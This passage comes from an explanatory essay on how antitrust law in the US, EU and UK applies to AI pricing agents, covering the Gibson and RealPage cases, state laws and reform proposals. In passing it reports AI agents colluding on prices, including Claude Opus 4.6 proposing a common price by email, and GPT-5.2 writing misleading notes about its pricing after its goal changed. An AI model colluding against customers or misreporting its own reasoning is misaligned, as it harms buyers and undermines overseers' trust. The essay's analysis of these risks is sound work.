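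US and EU law both have other provisions that need no agreement, but these are hard to use. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair methods of competition". It once issued an order against makers of a petrol additive, alleging that their separate pricing practices had softened competition. An appeals court overturned the order in 1984 because the Commission had shown neither an anticompetitive purpose nor the lack of a legitimate business reason. A shop that installs pricing software to save work has such a reason. In the EU, Article 102 forbids dominant firms to charge unfair prices, and several firms can be dominant together, but authorities have rarely used this rule against high prices.

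One good reason to leave parallel prices alone is that competitors' prices also rise together when a shared cost goes up. The legal scholar Donald Turner gave another in 1962, arguing that a court cannot sensibly order a firm to set prices as if it had no rivals, since any competent manager takes rivals into account. This argument about remedies is weaker for software, because a court could order a firm to change how its agent reacts to rivals.

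The legal position would change if the agents wrote to each other. An email like the one in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed a common price of $2.50 is ordinary evidence of a cartel. It is unsettled whether two programs can form an agreement that binds owners who knew nothing about it.

### Rivals who buy the same advice

Lawyers describe competitors that use the same pricing service as parts of a wheel. The supplier is the hub, its contracts with the competitors are the spokes, and an understanding among the competitors is the rim. If there is such an understanding, US law treats the arrangement as price-fixing, which is illegal *per se*, so nobody has to prove that it did harm. Otherwise, a court may still examine the contracts under the "rule of reason", weighing their actual effect on competition.

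In *Gibson*, the hub was Cendyn, a software company, and the spokes were its licences to casino hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. The hotels had adopted its software one by one between 2004 and about 2014. The software recommended room rates and could take competitors' public prices into account. Cendyn advertised that hotels accepted the recommendations 90 percent of the time. Hotel guests sued, alleging inflated rates. On appeal they dropped the claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves, which left only their challenge to the separate licences. The judges upheld the dismissal of the case without weighing the effects on competition, because nothing in the licences stopped a hotel from undercutting the others. They compared Cendyn to a market research firm, which several hotels can hire to learn what guests want while still competing for those guests.

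Cao and Hu's theory of two sellers who consult the same model shows a weakness in this comparison. Those sellers also keep their incentive to undercut each other, but prices can rise because both follow the model's advice.

The court left two questions open in footnotes. The guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the judges wrote that sharing such data might change their analysis. They also did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by handing binding price decisions to an outside company, a question that matters for agents that set prices themselves instead of recommending them.

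According to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026), the hotel guests asked the Supreme Court whether contracts between a shared pricing vendor and competing firms are "categorically exempt" from the rule of reason. The justices declined to hear the case in April 2026, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling remains binding in the western states but is not national law. In *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, the American Antitrust Institute objects that the ruling exempts an increasingly common practice that experts agree can raise prices.

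The judges were more worried about the opposite error. If every contract followed by higher prices could lead to a full antitrust case, they wrote, a hotel might have to defend its room rates in court because it had hired a painter for its dining room. Firms might also have to avoid a good supplier just because a competitor had found it first.

### What RealPage had to change

RealPage is the largest US supplier of software that sets rents. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords gave RealPage confidential data on leases, applications and occupancy, and its software used that data to recommend rents to competing landlords. The department also accused RealPage and the landlords of knowingly using the software to align their prices, and quoted them as saying that a rising tide raises all ships.

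Under the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage accepted these terms, among others, without admitting anything:

- With narrow exceptions, rent recommendations may not draw on a competing landlord's nonpublic data.
- Nonpublic data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old and must not come from a lease still in force.
- Three existing models may learn how states differ, but nothing more local.
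- A limit on daily changes in recommended rents must be the same for rises and cuts, and the landlord must choose it.
- RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting a recommendation or make it hard to reject one.

A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department can extend that period by up to 18 months. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Landlords have been settling separately. LivCor reached a $7 million deal with nine states, which the judge approved in June (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*). The department filed a proposed judgment against Willow Bridge in July.

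These terms would do little about independent agents, even if they bound companies other than RealPage. They still let the software use public data, including the rents and discounts that competitors advertise. In Fish and colleagues' study, GPT-4 sellers reached high prices with no information about their rivals except posted prices.

The term on daily changes is the most relevant to language-model agents because it concerns the pricing rule itself. Suppose a program may raise a rent by 5 percent a day but cut it by only 1 percent. A 10 percent rise then takes two days and a 10 percent cut takes 11, so rents go up quickly and come down slowly even if no landlord sees another's data. Equal limits remove that bias, but they would not stop two agents from settling at a high rent.

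### Two state laws

The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) amended the state's main antitrust law. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method used by two or more persons that relies on competitor data to influence a price or another commercial term. The data need not be confidential. If both shops use the same commercial model and show it each other's posted prices, they arguably share such an algorithm.

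That alone is legal. A person breaks the law by using or distributing the algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or by coercing someone into adopting its recommendations. The two shops have done neither. If they use different models, or their own programs, they may not have a common algorithm.

AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint has to make a conspiracy plausible, but it no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Customers of the two shops might therefore get far enough to demand the agents' logs, though they would still have to prove a conspiracy to win.

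New York's law covers only housing, but may go further there. Since 15 December 2025, a landlord may not "knowingly or with reckless disregard" set rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function" (quoted in Rosen, *Algorithmic Pricing*, 2025). According to HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025), such software collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more separately owned landlords and processes them. This part of the definition does not require the data to be confidential or the landlords to have agreed on anything.

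Read literally, the law could cover a landlord whose own language model looks up competitors' advertised rents and recommends what to charge. But a court might decide that software collects data "from" landlords only if they supply it. The law may also not survive in its present form. Foley's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) reports several lawsuits against New York's pricing laws on constitutional and other grounds.

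### What the authorities say now

In May 2026, Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, gave a speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, about pricing software. He said he was not announcing a new legal theory, and he treated the agreement among competitors, known as the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, as the deciding element in these cases. In 2024, a Seattle court had let a claim of *per se* illegal price-fixing through software go ahead. Courts in two hotel cases, including *Gibson*, had dismissed the claims mainly because the plaintiffs had not shown an agreement among the hotels.

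Glad then considered a language model as the hub. He said that most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, so competitors who knew this and entered confidential data could turn a model into the hub of a cartel. On intent, he looked to the people who decide to contribute to a system and rely on it. He would not accept "the model did it" as an account of a company's compliance. All his examples involve confidential data or some understanding between competitors, so the speech gives the two shops little reason to fear prosecution.

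Criminal liability is uncertain even for shared software. No court has tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools*. A 2015 case ended in a plea deal, and the Department of Justice considered criminal charges over rent-setting software but brought a civil case instead.

The UK's ban on anticompetitive agreements has much the same gap as Article 101, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a power that the US and the EU as a whole lack. It can investigate a whole market and order changes, including the sale of parts of a business, without proving wrongdoing. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) mentions this power in discussing algorithms that follow a price leader and punish deviations. The power could apply to the two shops, although a full market investigation would be disproportionate.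 Such an investigation also leads to remedies for the future, not fines for past prices.

The same text advises firms to test how a language model responds to different prompts and consider adding explicit instructions against collusion. Those instructions also need testing, because in the experiment by Riemer and colleagues, one such instruction lowered GPT-5.4's price but raised a small DeepSeek model's. The CMA has also published research and guidance for businesses under the title *Agentic AI and consumers*. Mondaq reports that a CMA paper on agentic AI warns that interactions between competing firms' agents may reduce competitive pressure.

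The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee or consultant under the firm's control, so a firm cannot escape liability for an illegal practice by blaming its software. That rule does not determine whether high prices are illegal when competitors reach them without contact. In July 2025, a senior Commission official said that several cartel investigations involved algorithmic pricing, and Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks* (2026) describes such investigations as still under way. These are unlikely to concern agents that raised prices independently, because a cartel case requires an agreement or a concerted practice.

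| Rule | What brings it into play | Does it reach two independent agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 | An agreement that restrains competition | No |
| EU Article 101 | An agreement or concerted practice | Probably not |
| RealPage judgment | RealPage's own products and conduct | No |
| California's AB 325 | A shared algorithm, plus a conspiracy or coercion | No, even if both use the same model |
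| New York's rent law | Rent advice from software that collects several landlords' data | Perhaps, but only for housing |
| UK market investigation | Competition that works badly, with or without a breach | Yes, but only to change future conduct |

### Banning a pricing rule

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), Joseph Harrington proposed closing the gap by making certain pricing algorithms illegal in themselves, whether or not anyone had agreed to use them. He argued that the law looks for communication because courts cannot see the strategies in managers' heads. An authority can inspect a program's strategy, however, by reading its code or by feeding it different market histories and recording the prices it sets.

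To decide which properties of pricing algorithms to ban, researchers would let algorithms learn in simulated markets and look for properties that are present when prices end up high and absent when prices end up competitive. They would then check that banning those properties lowers prices without taking away useful abilities, such as adjusting to changes in demand.

A language model's code contains no readable pricing rule, and the notes it writes can be misleading, as GPT-5.2's were after Tran and Yu changed its goal. That leaves Harrington's other method, in which the authority gives the agent market histories and observes how it reacts.

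It is also difficult to write the ban. A prohibition on following competitors' price cuts would catch sellers that only best-respond. With the demand formula of the standard market, such a seller follows a small price change at a rate of

$$\frac{s_i\,s_j}{1-s_i}$$

where $s_i$ is its own share of all potential customers and $s_j$ is its rival's. If each serves 47 percent, the rate is 0.42, so the seller cuts its price by about 4 cents when its rival cuts by 10. If each serves 20 percent, the rate is only 0.05. A seller with 80 percent whose rival has 19 percent follows at 0.76. A law that banned every response above 0.5 would condemn this last seller for competing, while a seller with a 20 percent share could respond almost ten times as strongly as competition explains. The legal limit would have to vary with the market, and firms would need to know it in advance.

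A ban on punishment would also miss high prices that involve no threats, like those in the theory of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues. A broader ban on supracompetitive prices would cover those cases, but courts would have to determine the competitive price of every product in dispute, which comes close to price regulation.

### Duties to test, and liability for foreseeable prices

Other proposals would regulate how firms use agents without changing the definition of collusion. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) propose that firms disclose the prompts they give pricing agents and simulate several wordings before using one. They also ask US authorities to define "safe harbours", conditions under which a firm can be sure its decisions count as independent.

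Jain and Kiran support this with a small experiment in which two firms run by Google's Gemini chose quantities of two products. Each firm took over one product after two rounds when the prompt was about efficiency, but the firms had specialised only partly by round five when it was about dominating the competition. They describe ten rounds for each prompt and no repetitions, so the difference could be chance. They also measured specialisation, which does not always harm customers, as some of Lin and colleagues' runs showed. The GPT-4 experiment is better evidence that a prompt's wording matters.

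Disclosure could backfire if competitors can read the prompts. A seller that publishes the instruction "match every price cut immediately" makes its threat to match more credible, which gives competitors one more reason not to cut. Firms should therefore disclose prompts to an authority in confidence.

A duty to keep records has fewer drawbacks. For each price, a firm could record the model version, the complete text the model received, its notes and its answer. Investigators could then reconstruct the information available to the agent, if the developer still offers that version.

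A stronger reform would borrow from negligence law and make a seller liable if it should have foreseen that its agent would keep prices above the competitive level. New York's "reckless disregard" standard is a step in this direction. Foreseeing this is difficult because the outcome also depends on competitors' agents, which the seller cannot inspect. Such a rule could also discourage testing, because a firm that finds a problem creates proof that it knew. A safe harbour for firms that test, report and correct the problem would reduce that risk, and so would mandatory testing, which certification would impose.

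The reforms could also reach too far. A small shop that faces uncertain liability may give up on pricing software or program it to ignore competitors. An agent that ignores competitors will not punish them, but it also will not respond when they make a better offer.

### What a test result could prove in court

A forced deviation test can show that an agent follows a rule that punishes price cuts. That could be the main evidence in a case under Harrington's proposal. Under the Sherman Act, it would show how a high price lasts, but not that the sellers agreed on it.

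Test results are more useful for showing what a firm knew. If a vendor's own simulations produced near-monopoly prices whenever two customers used its agent, the vendor would struggle to claim that it didn't foresee that outcome. If it then advertised the agent as working best when competitors use it too, and competitors signed up on that understanding, plaintiffs would have some initial evidence of a rim, meaning an agreement among those competitors. The Justice Department used the remark about rising tides in a similar way.

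Tests can also show that a firm made an effort to comply. Since November 2024, the department's criteria for evaluating compliance programmes have included whether companies assess the antitrust risks of AI and pricing software. A record of tests that led to changes would be good evidence that a firm does so. If there was an agreement, however, neither such a record nor a lawyer's approval is a defence, because, as Glad explained, prosecutors need only prove that the conduct was intentional.

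But a simulation cannot prove what happened in the real market. GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only some of Tran and Yu's sessions, so a court with such a result would still need the real market's prices and logs to learn what the agent did there. Glad expects software to leave investigators more evidence than paper-based cartels did, since every query to a language model can leave a record. Investigators may be unable to rerun the agent exactly, though, because OpenAI's service often gave Tran and Yu different answers to the same request.

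How much a positive result proves also depends on how common punishing agents are. Suppose, hypothetically, that one agent in ten punishes price cuts, and that a test detects 80 percent of these agents and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Among 1,000 agents, it flags 80 that punish and 45 that do not, so a flagged agent has a 64 percent chance of being one that punishes. That would be enough on this point in a US civil case, where a claim has to be more likely true than false, but far too little for a criminal conviction. Nobody has measured the real rates for commercial agents, which is also a problem because US judges consider a method's error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence.

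The test also does not establish the amount of damages. To calculate them, a court has to use real costs and demand to estimate what customers would have paid under competition.

### When one seller leads and another profits

In Jun Yeong Lee's mixed markets, the seller that kept the price up often earned less than the one just below it. An extreme case in the standard market shows why this is awkward for the law. One seller charges 1.92 and does not react, and the other charges its best response of 1.66:

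| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.92 | 1.66 |
| Profit, compared with 22.3 at the Nash price | 20.1 | 41.2 |
| Overcharge paid by its customers | about 10 | about 12 |

Without an agreement, neither seller is liable in the US. The leader has set a high price on its own, which is legal, and the follower has undercut it, which competition law is meant to encourage. Harrington's ban would not cover them either, since the leader never punishes and the follower only best-responds. A penalty based on extra profit would fall entirely on the follower, although the leader's price made that profit possible, while one based on the overcharge would fall on both.

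If the two had agreed on these prices, their liability would hardly depend on whether they profited. In a US damages case, each member of a cartel is liable for the whole overcharge, tripled, and cannot make the others pay their share. The leader could owe about 65 per period even though the arrangement left it worse off than competition. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2014, in a case about lifts, that customers of a firm outside a cartel can also claim damages from the cartel's members if the cartel allowed that firm to raise its prices. That rule helps customers of a follower that made no agreement, but only if other sellers did.

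It would be hard to hold a merchant liable for foreseeable prices here, because the merchant cannot tell from its own agent alone whether the agent will lead, follow or compete. A vendor or developer that has tested the agent against several others is better able to predict this.
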